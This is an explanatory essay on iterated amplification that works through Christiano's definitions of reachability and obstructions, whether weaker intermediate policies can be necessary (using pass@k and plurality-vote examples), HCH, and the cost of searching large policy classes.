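# Local and global search for policies in iterated amplification

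## What is iterated amplification, and when can one policy be reached from another?

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks that people can neither perform nor judge well by themselves. Training needs a signal, either a correct answer to copy, such as a person's label for a photograph, or a score to raise, such as a program's score for a game of Go. But some questions offer neither, and *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system, where human judgment may be far from the best available and data on how the city fares arrive ten years late. Iterated amplification tries to build the missing signal by having a human overseer work through a hard question with the help of many copies of the current AI system. The system then learns to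 give the group's answer quickly and alone. This training makes the copies better helpers, so the overseer can take on harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

Paul Christiano had defined the central step two years earlier, in an October 2016 essay that he later reposted on the forum LessWrong as paulfchristiano (2019), *Capability amplification*. Its basic object is a *policy*, a mapping from inputs to outputs, such as from questions to answers or from observations to actions. In his example, policy A is a weak question-answering system that answers "I don't know" when asked whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A person with twenty seconds and access to A can still work out the answer. She asks A how to quantify solubility, and learns that one measures how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. She then asks how much of each dissolves in a litre.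 A answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, so she concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble.

A could not produce that comparison, but the person and A together could. Christiano calls the combined system the *amplification* of A and writes it A⁺. It is the policy that results when an overseer can consult copies of A, and use any other available tool, within a time limit. The copies can cooperate in many ways. In the simplest scheme in the essay, one copy writes a hint for a second copy, which then answers. In a more complex one, a leader creates further copies and asks them questions, and those copies can create copies of their own. A⁺ can take much longer to run than A. Christiano's working figures are one second for A and a full day for A⁺.

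A policy that needs a day per question makes a poor assistant, so the method has a second step, *distillation*, which trains a fast policy to reproduce the behaviour of the amplified one. In one full round, the overseer takes many questions like the salt question from a large pool. She splits each one up, collects A's answers to the pieces and writes down a final answer. A learning algorithm then receives only the questions and final answers, and adjusts a new policy B until B gives those answers directly. If the training works, B can compare salt with sugar in one second. In the next round, the overseer can use such a comparison as a single step, for instance in ranking a dozen substances, so B⁺ can answer questions that A⁺ could not.

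The loop can start from nothing. Christiano writes ∅ for the trivial policy, which always outputs nil. Copies of ∅ are no help, so ∅⁺ is simply what the overseer can do from scratch. Training on ∅⁺ gives a first real policy A₁, amplifying A₁ gives a target for A₂, and so on up. (His sketch has the overseer's side supply a reward for training, where the later experiments had the new policy copy answers.)

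### The 2018 experiments and their descendants

Christiano and colleagues ran this loop on a small scale. They called the learning agent X and the overseer H, and ran four processes in parallel. In the first, H and X answered questions together, and the system stored H's subquestions and conclusions. The second trained a model, H′, to imitate H's part, so the team didn't have to consult H every time. The third used H′ and X to answer many new questions, and the fourth trained X to predict those answers. H was a hand-written algorithm for splitting questions rather than a person, because a human training signal would introduce complications, according to OpenAI, where the team did the work.

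The five tasks were puzzles. In one, X receives a permutation σ of up to 64 elements and must find where σ, applied k times, sends an element x. H breaks the question down by halving the exponent. To find σ¹³(x), for example, H asks X for σ⁶(x), asks X to apply σ⁶ to the result, and then looks up σ once more. X then trains on the original question and its answer, but not on the halving steps. The other four tasks were evaluating a variable in a long series of assignments, summing a function over a wildcard pattern, finding distances in a directed graph, and finding which labelled tree a node belongs to.

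The experiments compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning, in which X trains on true answers. Amplification learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly, and used about twice the computation per question. It needed less expert input. Supervised learning used tens of millions of correct examples, while the amplified runs called the splitting algorithm between 6,000 and 24,000 times, depending on the task. X remained less accurate than H′ and X together throughout, since it was learning to imitate them. Errors also built up with depth. On the permutation task, the pair did slightly worse at one level of difficulty than X did at the level below, because each right answer at the higher level depends on several right answers at the lower one.

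This was good evidence that the loop can be stable without an outside score to guide it. As the three researchers said, it was not evidence that people can split up real problems. It also didn't bear on how to choose the next policy, because they always trained X towards the best target they had.

Research under the method's own name has since mostly stopped. According to an undated forum post, *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?*, the organisation Ought tried to break problems into pieces that a person could each finish quickly, but the attempts failed and Ought became largely inactive. The post questions whether this failure rules out amplification, which does not require quick pieces. It received no replies. Oversight researchers now mostly mention the 2018 work as a precursor. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) lists it as background, and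 *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) credits it as an inspiration for a system that collects a user's preferences through a tree of small choices.

The two steps, however, are in regular use. For *Recursive Language Models* (2025), researchers recorded a 480-billion-parameter model working through long documents by calling a model again on parts of them, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a filtered set of the recordings. That was a single round, and the fast policy learned from a much larger model rather than from an amplified version of itself. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) describes a loop in which a 4-billion-parameter model attempts planning problems and researchers fine-tune it on the successful attempts, then repeat. The fifth generation solved more than twice as many problems as the original in all three domains. But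 the training signal comes from a check on the plan, and Christiano's method was meant for cases that have no such check. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that AI companies might run the full loop on language models, amplifying a model by letting it reason at length and then distilling the conclusions. He took the Go program AlphaGo Zero as proof of concept, but allowed that the process might plateau quickly with language models.

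The recent work closest to the 2018 experiments is *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026). A model answers the parts of a problem, a rule combines the answers into a label for the whole, and the model trains on the labels and moves on to larger problems. On three algorithmic tasks, including adding long numbers and finding a route through a grid of rooms, the model became accurate on problems well beyond the range of its initial training. Models that trained on their own direct answers to the larger problems made little or no such progress on addition and the grids. The results depended heavily on initial accuracy. A model that initially solved 99.4% of single rooms reached a mean accuracy of 80.9% on grids of two to thirteen rooms, while one that began at 79.9% reached only 19.4%. Christiano's definitions are an attempt to describe where loops of this kind stop.

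### Reachability

We first fix a *policy class* 𝒜 and an ordering ⪰ on policies. The class contains the policies we can run efficiently, for instance everything a ten-layer neural network can implement. We write A ⪰ B if we are at least as happy with A as with B in any situation we think might arise in practice.

That *pointwise* comparison leaves many pairs of policies unranked. If one policy is better at chemistry and another is better at law, neither is at least as good as the other in every situation. A commenter called Hoagy suggested comparing policies on average, over the situations one expects to meet. This ranks any two policies, but, as Hoagy conceded, the guarantee is much weaker, since a policy can be better on average and still fail badly in some situations.

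Christiano then defines reachability in two clauses. C is *reachable* from A if

- A⁺ ⪰ C, or
- there is an intermediate policy B in 𝒜 that is reachable from A and that can reach C.

He then restates this as a chain of policies within 𝒜 that starts at A and ends at C, where each policy is "no better than the amplification of the previous policy." In a comment under the essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that this restatement is too loose. When some pairs of policies are unranked, C can be "no better than" A⁺ because the two are incomparable. Suppose A⁺ is excellent at chemistry and ignorant of law, and C is the reverse. C is not better than A⁺, so the loose wording permits a step from A to C, even though A⁺ can't teach law. Shah's wording instead requires the amplification of each policy in the chain to be at least as good as the next policy, so a step from A to C requires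 A⁺ ⪰ C.

Shah also noted that reachability is the *transitive closure* of the relation A → C, which holds when A⁺ ⪰ C. The transitive closure is the smallest relation that contains every single step and allows steps to be chained, so if B is reachable from A and C is reachable from B, then C is reachable from A.

Christiano had expected a simpler definition, in which C is reachable from A if repeatedly amplifying A eventually produces a policy at least as good as C. That relation is not transitive. A⁺ may be at least as good as B, and B⁺ at least as good as C, even though no number of amplifications of A matches C. This can happen if B gains more from amplification than A⁺ does, despite being no better than A⁺. Christiano's actual definition allows for this case because the next policy only has to lie in 𝒜 and be no better than A⁺ anywhere. It need not be the best policy available or even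 resemble A⁺.

Christiano describes the aim of amplification research as making as many policies as possible reachable from ∅, ideally all of 𝒜.

### Obstructions

An *obstruction* divides 𝒜 into two parts, 𝓛 and 𝓗, such that A⁺ ⪰ C fails for every A in 𝓛 and every C in 𝓗. No policy in 𝓛 can be amplified into one at least as good as a policy in 𝓗, so no chain that starts in 𝓛 can reach 𝓗.

If a policy C, other than A itself, is not reachable from A, then an obstruction exists. To prove this, let 𝓛 consist of A and everything reachable from A, and let 𝓗 be the rest of 𝒜, which includes C. If this division were not an obstruction, some B in 𝓛 and some D in 𝓗 would satisfy B⁺ ⪰ D. Then D would be reachable from A, in one step if B is A and through B otherwise. So D would belong to 𝓛, which contradicts its being in 𝓗.

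Conversely, if there is an obstruction, no chain can lead from 𝓛 to 𝓗. Any such chain would have a first link that crosses from 𝓛 into 𝓗, and the obstruction rules that link out. Reachability and obstructions therefore describe the same boundary, and Christiano wanted researchers to work on it from both sides, by finding good amplification procedures, which show that many policies are reachable, and matching obstructions, which show that no others are.

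In his example, the overseer's brain encodes a function f that randomly assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits, and the only way to learn a value is to feed her the string at one bit per second. Amplification runs for N seconds, so nobody can learn from her the value of f on a string longer than N bits. Let 𝓛 be the set of policies in 𝒜 that can be implemented by looking up f only on strings of at most N bits. Amplifying a policy in 𝓛 combines it with the overseer, who can supply values of f only for strings within the same limit, so the amplified policy is also in 𝓛. Repeated amplification from a policy in 𝓛 therefore never reaches one that requires knowing f on a string of N + 1 bits.

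How much this matters depends on what f encodes. If the bits are arbitrary, nothing is lost, because any others would work as well. If they hold detailed facts about the overseer's values, Christiano thinks the loss is tolerable, because an agent could still understand that she wants to stay in control and wants nothing terrible to happen, and could learn the rest later. The loss is bad if f encodes how to act effectively, for instance how to make accurate predictions, because competitors that have f could then outperform a policy without it.

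Under the strict definition, however, this example is not an obstruction. The argument shows that amplification never leads out of 𝓛, but an obstruction also requires that no amplified policy from 𝓛 be at least as good as even one policy in 𝓗. Take the policy W that answers 1 − f(x) to every string x. Implementing W requires knowing f on long strings, so W lies in 𝓗. Since W is always wrong, the unaided overseer is at least as good (assuming that a guess or a blank is no worse than a wrong answer), and ∅⁺ ⪰ W holds. An overseer who was given W and knew that it was always wrong could reverse its answers and recover f on long strings. The policy that answers correctly is therefore reachable from ∅ through W. The example can be repaired by requiring that each new policy be produced by training on the previous amplification, because information about long strings could then enter only by luck.

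Christiano gives another possible obstruction, which involves no random bits. He imagines using people who have never learned calculus, and who each have only one day, to write a very good textbook on general relativity. Perhaps none of them could understand the theory within a day. The understanding would then have to be spread across many people, none of whom has it individually, yet together they would have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. He considers this a hard problem but does not prove that it is impossible.

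Shin and colleagues have measured something very like an obstruction. A set of outputs is closed if combining correct answers from the set always gives an answer in the set. If the combining rule makes no errors, an output outside a closed set can become a training label only if it is already a correct answer to one of the parts. One of their tasks is to find the length of the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. The rule splits the string in two and returns the length of the longer run found in either half. Joining 01111 to 11200 makes a run of six 1s, but the rule returns four. Filtering could remove such wrong labels, but it left the long runs with no correct labels. When a run across the join was three symbols longer than the longest run in either half, accuracy fell almost to zero, with or without filtering.

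Their addition task had a different result. The rule there adds blocks of digits separately and writes the sums side by side, which gives a wrong answer when a carry passes from one block to the next. The filter discarded every such case, but the trained model still solved sums of this kind in the test. Shin and colleagues suggest that it had learned to carry within blocks and applied this at new positions. So a distilled policy can be better than the labels it learned from. Christiano's definition doesn't count such gains, so even if amplification provably cannot get past some point, training might.

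### Choosing the next policy

Anyone who runs the loop has to pick one of the chains that the definition allows. The obvious choice is to follow the *greedy rule*, which is to always distil the best policy available and amplify it next. The 2018 experiments roughly followed this rule. The alternative is to use a *weaker intermediate*, a policy chosen for the next round even though a better one was available.

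Search methods also differ in which candidates they consider. *Local search* improves the current policy in small steps, each judged from the policy reached so far, much as ordinary neural network training adjusts a model's parameters a little at a time. *Global search* chooses among all the candidates in 𝒜, however far they are from the current policy. Either can use the greedy rule. But nothing directs local search toward a weaker intermediate policy that is far from the current one and looks bad from there.

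Christiano's argument seems to rely on the greedy rule at one point. He considers amplifying ∅ repeatedly without distillation, and argues that under some simple assumptions the sequence converges to a limit he calls Ω. He writes that if there is anything Ω cannot do, we have found an unreachable policy. That follows only if no detour through a worse policy can get further than improving at every step, but the detour W does get further.

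Reachability means that a chain exists, but the definition doesn't say how to find the next policy in the chain when it isn't simply the best one available. Another commenter, Chris Leong, noted that a worse policy may amplify better than a better one, so he thought the definition was of little use without an algorithm for choosing which worse policy to amplify. Hoagy added that there are exponentially many policies no better than A⁺, with no clear way to identify the ones that would amplify beyond it. To pick W out of 𝒜 deliberately, one would already have to know f on the long strings, which is what the chain was supposed to provide.

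## Can a weaker policy be the necessary next step?

Leong wanted an algorithm for choosing which worse policy to amplify, but in his comment on paulfchristiano's essay, he wrote that the problem "doesn't seem very tractable at all."

The missing algorithm matters only if a weaker policy can amplify better than a stronger one. If stronger policies always amplified at least as well as weaker ones, an overseer could take the best candidate in every round and ignore the rest. Small examples show that a weaker policy can amplify better, and that sometimes the only chain of policies leading to a target includes one that looks like a mistake. But these examples depend on particular ways of comparing and using policies, and changing those can make the weaker policy unnecessary.

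### Weaker than A⁺, or weaker than another candidate

Nearly every policy that comes out of a round is weaker than the amplified policy it learned from, because it has to answer faster. A⁺ may take a day to answer a question that its successor must answer in a second, so 𝒜 may contain no policy that matches A⁺. In the 2018 experiments, the learner stayed less accurate than the pair it was imitating. The forum critique *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* writes the loop as A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])), where H is the human. Any loss in the distillation step shows up in A[n+1]. The loop has no step for choosing between policies, since training returns one policy and that policy goes into the next round.

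Leong's worry is about choosing between candidates. Suppose A⁺ is good enough to train either of two policies, B and B′, and B′ is better. An overseer could easily face this choice, for instance after running the training twice with different settings. She would need a reason to use B, the weaker policy, as the intermediate.

### When the best candidate is always enough

Two conditions together guarantee that she never has such a reason. Neither Christiano nor the commenters proved this, but a short proof is possible.

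The first condition is that amplification is *order-preserving*, meaning that A ⪰ B always implies A⁺ ⪰ B⁺. The second is that there is always a greatest candidate for the next round. The candidates are the policies in 𝒜 that A⁺ is at least as good as, and a greatest candidate is one that is at least as good as every other candidate.

Let G₀, G₁, G₂, … be the chain that the greedy rule produces, and let B₀, B₁, B₂, … be any other chain from the same starting policy. Then Gₙ ⪰ Bₙ for every n, by induction. At n = 0 the two policies are the same. Suppose Gₙ ⪰ Bₙ. Order preservation gives Gₙ⁺ ⪰ Bₙ⁺, and Bₙ⁺ ⪰ Bₙ₊₁ by the definition of a chain. Therefore Gₙ⁺ ⪰ Bₙ₊₁, so Bₙ₊₁ is a candidate for Gₙ₊₁. The greedy rule selects the greatest candidate, so Gₙ₊₁ ⪰ Bₙ₊₁.

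If some chain reaches a target policy C in n rounds, the greedy chain has a policy at least as good as C after n rounds. A detour through a weaker policy therefore can't reach a better policy than the greedy chain does, or reach an equally good one in fewer rounds. This holds even if amplification doesn't improve a policy.

Order preservation implies that a weaker policy is never necessary when a better candidate is available. If a chain passes through B although a better candidate B′ was available, B′ can replace B. The previous policy can train B′ by assumption, and B′⁺ ⪰ B⁺ by order preservation, so B′ can train whatever B was going to train. But order preservation can't settle a choice between two candidates when neither is at least as good as the other, so the greedy rule also needs a greatest candidate.

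Each of the two orderings helps with one condition but makes the other harder to meet. Any two policies can be compared by average score, so a finite class always has at least one best candidate. Finiteness is a mild assumption, since a neural network stored at finite precision has finitely many settings. But average scores discard information that amplification uses. Pointwise comparison keeps more of this information but leaves many candidates unranked.

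### Ten problems and a perfect checker

Suppose we have ten problems and a program that checks answers without error. Policy P always solves six of the problems and never solves the other four. Policy Q solves each of the ten with probability 0.3. On its own, P scores 0.60 on average and Q scores 0.30.

We can amplify each policy by drawing ten answers to every problem and having the checker pick a correct one if there is any. P still scores 0.60, because the extra samples only repeat its successes and failures. Q misses a given problem only if all ten attempts fail, which has probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03, so its amplified score is about 0.97. Q would already be ahead with three samples, at 0.66.

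Researchers call this amplified score *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a policy solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its pass@k on that problem is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

and its score on a benchmark is the average of this over the problems. According to *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), the measure first appeared with HumanEval, a benchmark of programming tasks. Nobody knows p in practice, so researchers draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and use the estimate that *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives as standard:

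1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. With three correct answers out of ten, pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.92. Putting the observed rate of 0.3 into the first formula would give 0.83, and estimates made this way are too low on average.

P loses to Q because even a small chance of success adds up over repeated attempts. Raising the chance on a hopeless problem from 0 to 0.3 lifts its pass@10 from 0 to 0.97, while raising it from 0.3 to 1 adds only 0.03. More generally, *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that, for a given average success rate, pass@k is highest when the rate is the same on every problem. The average therefore doesn't determine how well a policy will amplify. A policy can raise its average by perfecting what it already does fairly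 well and still lose the occasional successes that sampling could have exploited.

Pointwise comparison prevents this reversal. If one policy is at least as likely as another to solve each problem, its pass@k is also at least as high on each problem, so the checker procedure preserves the ordering. But P and Q are now unranked, since P is better on six problems and Q on four. Suppose the target is a policy that solves each of the ten problems with chance 0.9. Q can reach it in one step, but P can't. If an overseer has both policies, the pointwise ordering gives them no reason to pick Q.

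A policy with P's success on the six problems and Q's on the other four would be at least as good as both and would remove the dilemma. Policy iteration, a classic method for solving small decision problems, can always combine policies in this way. But a class of neural networks of limited size may not contain the combination.

Votes on yes-or-no questions behave similarly. When there is no checker, an overseer can sample many answers and return the most common one. With only two possible answers, a policy that is more likely to be right on every question also does at least as well in the vote on every question. Average accuracy again doesn't show how well a policy will do under voting. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) constructs five cases that all have an average accuracy of 75% on a single vote. In one, the predictor is always right on two thirds of the questions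 and right a quarter of the time on the rest. Voting lowers its accuracy towards 67%, because more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win on the remaining third. In another, the predictor is always right on 24 questions out of 49 and right 51% of the time on the others, and voting very slowly raises its accuracy towards 100%.

### Worse on every question and better in a vote

With more than two possible answers, even the pointwise ordering fails to protect the greedy rule. Consider two policies with these chances on every question:

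- A gives the right answer 45% of the time and one particular wrong answer 55% of the time.
- B gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the rest over six wrong answers, at 10% each.

On every question, A is more likely than B to be right. But A's most common answer is wrong, while B's is right. If we sample each policy many times and return the *plurality* answer (the one with the most votes), we will therefore usually get a wrong answer from A and the right one from B. Counting a tie for first place as a failure, a vote of eleven samples is right 37% of the time for A and 73% for B. With 101 samples, it is right about 16% of the time for A and over 99.9% for B.

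The mathematics comes from Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns a choice between two options. If each juror is independently more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is more likely to be right than any one juror, and its reliability approaches certainty as the jury grows. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) extended the theorem to plurality votes over any number of options. Each voter then needs only to be more likely to choose the right option than any single wrong one, even if they are right less than half the time. B meets this condition, with 40% against 10%, but A fails it, with 45% against 55%.

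How many votes this takes depends on the margin between the most common answer and the next. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that K independent votes over m possible answers return the most common one with probability at least

1 − (m − 1)e^(−Kγ²/2),

where γ is the margin. B's margin is 0.3, so 143 votes are enough to guarantee the right answer with 99% probability. (The true number is much smaller, since the bound is loose.) A's margin is 0.1 in favour of the error, and 922 votes guarantee the *wrong* answer with the same probability.

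Liu proves a closely related result for two policies that answer a three-choice question correctly with the same probability, somewhere between a third and a half. If one policy always makes the same error and the other divides its errors equally between the two wrong answers, then as the number of votes grows, the accuracy of the first policy's vote tends to 0% and the second's to 100%. The policy with scattered errors can therefore be slightly less accurate, as B is, and still produce the more accurate vote. Go programmers saw a similar effect when a stronger move-picker made the search built around it play worse.

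Scattered errors are common in at least one real model. Bay and Yearick analysed a log in which a one-billion-parameter Llama model answered 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times each. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but the right answer was the most common one on 45%. So on about a quarter of the problems, the model was usually wrong but voting still worked, as it does for B. On another 43%, at least one sample was right but the most common answer was wrong. These results show that accuracy on one attempt is a poor guide to accuracy after a vote. They come from a single small model, though, so they don't show whether more accurate models tend to err more like A or more like B.

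### A target with only one way in

A and B can now serve as steps in a chain of policies. This example is invented, except that the starting policy S and the result of its vote come from a table in List and Goodin. Let 𝒜 contain four policies, S, A, B and C. Each policy's answer probabilities are the same on every question. Amplification is a plurality vote over eleven samples, and a tie for first place again counts as a failure. The target C is right 70% of the time.

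| Policy | Right alone | Wrong answers | Right after a vote of 11 | Policies it can train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 35% | 20%, 15%, 15%, 15% | 50.6% | S, A, B |
| A | 45% | 55% | 36.7% | S |
| B | 40% | six at 10% each | 73.0% | S, A, B, C |

The overseer starts with S, whose vote is right 50.6% of the time, which is enough to train A or B but not C. Following the greedy rule, she trains A, since A's 45% beats B's 40%. The vote over A is right only 36.7% of the time, so the only policy she can train from it is S. From S she picks A again, and the cycle repeats. If she instead keeps A because it is the best policy so far, progress stops there.

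If she trains B instead, the vote is right 73.0% of the time and she can then train C. Every chain from S to C must pass through B, because no other policy in the table can train C. So a weaker intermediate is necessary here, under either ordering. A greatest candidate exists in every round, and only order preservation fails, since A ⪰ B but B⁺ beats A⁺.

The example depends largely on 𝒜 containing only four policies. Suppose 𝒜 also contained a policy that was right 46% of the time and scattered its errors as B does. S could train it, the greedy rule would select it ahead of A, and its vote would do even better than B's. So the example needs a class in which more accurate policies scatter their errors less. A network of fixed size could plausibly face such a trade-off, but the arithmetic doesn't establish this.

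Christiano's definition permits a step to any policy in 𝒜 that S⁺ is at least as good as, but ordinary distillation copies the answers of S⁺, errors included, so it pulls the new policy towards the error pattern of S⁺. To train B on purpose, the overseer would need to know that B's pattern of errors is worth having.

### Using more votes, or choosing better among them

B stops being necessary once the overseer takes a vote over enough samples. According to List and Goodin's table, a vote of 51 samples from S is right 88.3% of the time. S can then train C directly, without A or B. An obstruction for one amplification procedure may disappear in one that uses slightly more compute.

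She might also use a checker instead of a vote. With a perfect checker and eleven samples, A finds a right answer 99.9% of the time and B 99.6%, so A is ahead again, as one would expect. Bay and Yearick place other methods between voting and perfect checking. A perfect checker makes use of every right answer that appears, while a scoring model that merely favours common answers does no better than a vote. Iterated amplification was meant for tasks that have no perfect checker. Bay and Yearick point out that such checkers exist for only a few kinds of task, such as proofs in a formal language or numerical questions with a known answer.

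Voting can return a wrong answer even when the policy is usually right. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) describes how this happens when a question has several correct answers, which split the vote. For example, a policy might be right 80% of the time but divide this equally among five valid answers, at 16% each, and give the same invalid answer the other 20% of the time. A vote over many samples then returns the invalid answer. A checker that can recognise validity fails only if every sample is invalid, which has probability 0.2ᴷ for K samples. An overseer who compared policies only by their votes would reject this one because of a flaw in her own procedure.

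Selecting better among existing answers can correct only some failures. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) reports results for three models that each answered the same 150 questions sixteen times. The majority vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one of the sixteen answers was right in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the samples included a right answer 43% of the time, so even perfect selection would have left more than half of the failures uncorrected. Generating more answers could correct some of these, but it could also replace a correct vote with an incorrect answer.

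P is stuck in the same way. It never produces a solution to four of its ten problems, so choosing better among its answers would not solve them. The overseer would have to contribute something herself, or keep Q in an archive and consult it on those four.

Knowledge about a policy's errors can replace a checker. If she knew that A's most common answer was always wrong, she could return the runner-up instead. That rule is right 63% of the time with eleven samples and 84% with 101. But it would discard B's right answer in most votes. The rule is like reversing the answers of W, the always-wrong policy in Christiano's random-function example. In both cases, a better procedure makes the policy useful only if she already knows something specific about it.

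### Ranking policies by what they can imitate

Another way to restore order preservation is to change what "at least as good" means. Suppose A counts as at least as good as B if the overseer has an instruction that makes A give the answers B would have given. By adding that instruction to each request, she can do anything with copies of A that she could have done with copies of B. A⁺ can therefore imitate B⁺, provided that she can use the copies however she likes and isn't tied to a fixed vote. Under this ordering, a weaker intermediate policy is never necessary.

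It also closes the gap in Christiano's random-function example. The unaided overseer no longer counts as at least as good as W, since she can't produce W's answers on long strings without knowing the function they invert. The step from ∅ to W is therefore no longer legitimate, so Christiano's division of 𝒜 becomes a true obstruction.

But this ordering leaves even more pairs of policies unranked than the pointwise ordering does. If each of two policies contains information the other lacks, neither can imitate the other. The overseer may then have many candidates and no greatest one, so although she no longer has to consider weaker policies, she still has to choose among the candidates.

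Only experiments can settle whether a real model can usefully imitate a less accurate one. In the earlier example, A would have to scatter its errors on request. Bay and Yearick list some ways to spread out a language model's answers, such as varying the prompt or raising the temperature (a setting that makes sampling more random). They propose an experiment to test whether this improves votes, but haven't run it. According to *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025), spreading out the answers can make a vote worse if it lowers the right answer's rank. The vote improves in the long run only if the right answer overtakes every wrong one. With a checker, any spread that adds some chance of a right answer helps.

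### Amplifying without distilling

The overseer has to choose the next policy because she has to fit the amplified policy back into 𝒜. If she never distils, she has no choice to make, and this is how Christiano arrives at the limit Ω. Let H be the human together with all the tools other than A. Then ∅⁺ is a simple computation that uses H. Amplifying it again gives ∅⁺⁺, which uses H and ∅⁺. Since ∅⁺ is itself built from H, ∅⁺⁺ can be rewritten in terms of H alone. The same is true at every later step of the sequence that leads to Ω. Ω is a fixed point, so further amplification leaves it unchanged.

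If amplification is order-preserving for all policies, including those too slow to belong to 𝒜, this sequence does at least as well as any chain. The proof is the earlier induction with one step removed. Suppose n amplifications of ∅ give a policy at least as good as Bₙ. Amplifying once more gives a policy at least as good as Bₙ⁺, and so at least as good as Bₙ₊₁. 𝒜 doesn't have to contain a greatest candidate, because the overseer keeps the amplified policy itself. Since ∅⁺ is at least as good as ∅, the sequence also never gets worse. Under these assumptions, and if the comparison carries over to the limit, Christiano is right that anything Ω can't do is unreachable.

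In the four-policy case, two rounds are enough for the overseer to match C without training A or B, because a vote among eleven results, each a vote of eleven samples from S, is right more than 70% of the time. This takes 121 samples per question, and a third round would take 1,331. Christiano notes that undistilled amplification requires exponential computation in general, and that Ω itself is uncomputable.

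He describes Ω as very similar to HCH, a process that paulfchristiano (2018) introduces in *Humans Consulting HCH*. In the example there, a man called Hugh has a question-answering machine that answers as Hugh would if he had the machine. So he consults a copy of himself, who consults another copy, and so on without end. HCH is a recursive abbreviation of the title.

The commenter cousin_it asked what a finite version could do with ten levels, if each person had one day and could ask the level below ten questions. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass each other pointers to large stores of notes. He added that most people were less optimistic. Cousin_it was also doubtful, since one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus. A full tree of this size would take about 1.1 billion days of human thought,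 or three million years, to answer one question. With distillation, the overseer would instead need ten rounds of training, and in each round a single person would consult fast policies.

HCH may also bring back a different choice, one between fixed points. Cousin_it pointed out that a process defined as a fixed point can have many of them, some bad. He imagined an answer that brainwashes its reader into returning the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH isn't uniquely defined if the chain of questions can go on forever, and that someone would have to rule out bad solutions. Building up from ∅ avoids this problem at every finite stage, because the first policy is given and each later one follows from it.

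HCH has to be approximated in practice, and Christiano's approximations reintroduce a learned system. In one version, an algorithm predicts what a human would say after consulting the algorithm's own predictions. Another commenter, Rafael Harth, described how to build this in stages, with a separate round of training for each. The resulting system can't be more capable than the underlying algorithm, and Christiano's intuition was that it would probably be less capable. Each stage again has to fit into a policy that is practical to run, so the overseer is back to selecting from 𝒜.

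## How hard is it to search a very large set of policies?

In a comment on paulfchristiano's essay, Hoagy objected to the definition of reachability because of the number of candidate policies. If exponentially many policies are available and nothing marks the ones worth amplifying, progress can stall even where there is no obstruction, because the overseer can't find the chain that leads to the target. Hoagy called this "an exponential obstacle to progress even within a partition" and concluded that the definition needs to be stronger.

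### Counting the candidates

If a policy receives one of ten inputs and returns one of four outputs, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible policies. Suppose each input has one right output, all wrong outputs are equally bad, and A⁺ is right on seven inputs. A policy is then no better than A⁺ on any input if it is wrong on the three inputs A⁺ gets wrong, whatever it does on the other seven. That is true of 4⁷ × 3³ = 442,368 policies, or 42% of the total. Even if A⁺ were wrong on all ten inputs, 3¹⁰ = 59,049 policies would be no better. Each extra input multiplies these counts by at least three.

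Descriptions of n bits can specify up to 2ⁿ different policies. The ten answers above take 20 bits. With 300 bits, or about 38 characters of plain text, there are 2 × 10⁹⁰ possibilities, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### One useful candidate among N

Suppose exactly one of N candidates amplifies beyond the point where the overseer is stuck, and testing any other candidate reveals only that it isn't the right one. Computer scientists call this a needle-in-the-haystack problem. Droste, Jansen and Wegener prove in *Upper and Lower Bounds for Randomized Search Heuristics in Black-Box Optimization* (2003) that even the best search method needs (N + 1)/2 tests on average.

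To see why, suppose the needle is equally likely to be any of the N candidates. After any number of failures, all the untested candidates are still equally likely to be the needle, so no order of testing is better than another. The needle is equally likely to turn up on any test from the first to the Nth, so finding it takes (N + 1)/2 tests on average. For the 442,368 candidates above, this is about 221,000 tests. Random guessing that keeps no record of earlier tests takes N tests on average, about twice as many.

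Keeping a record saves far more work when the overseer is looking for a chain. With 1,000 policies and chains of five steps, there are 1,000⁵ = 10¹⁵ possible chains. But a policy's amplification doesn't depend on how the overseer arrived at that policy, so she can amplify each policy once and record which others it can train. She needs at most 1,000 amplifications to find out whether the target is reachable by a chain of any length.

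This search is the usual way to find a route through a network. The policies are points, and an arrow runs from B to C when B⁺ ⪰ C. The computation required grows with the size of the network, not the number of routes. But a network of n-bit policies can have 2ⁿ points, so for large n the list of policies would be too long to store.

### When a short program describes the network

Suppose she tries to avoid the list by reasoning about the rule behind it, which is a short program that takes the descriptions of any two policies and quickly reports whether an arrow connects them. The program fully specifies the network, but deciding from it whether C is reachable from A is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input (like n² rather than 2ⁿ). A PSPACE-complete problem is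 in this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

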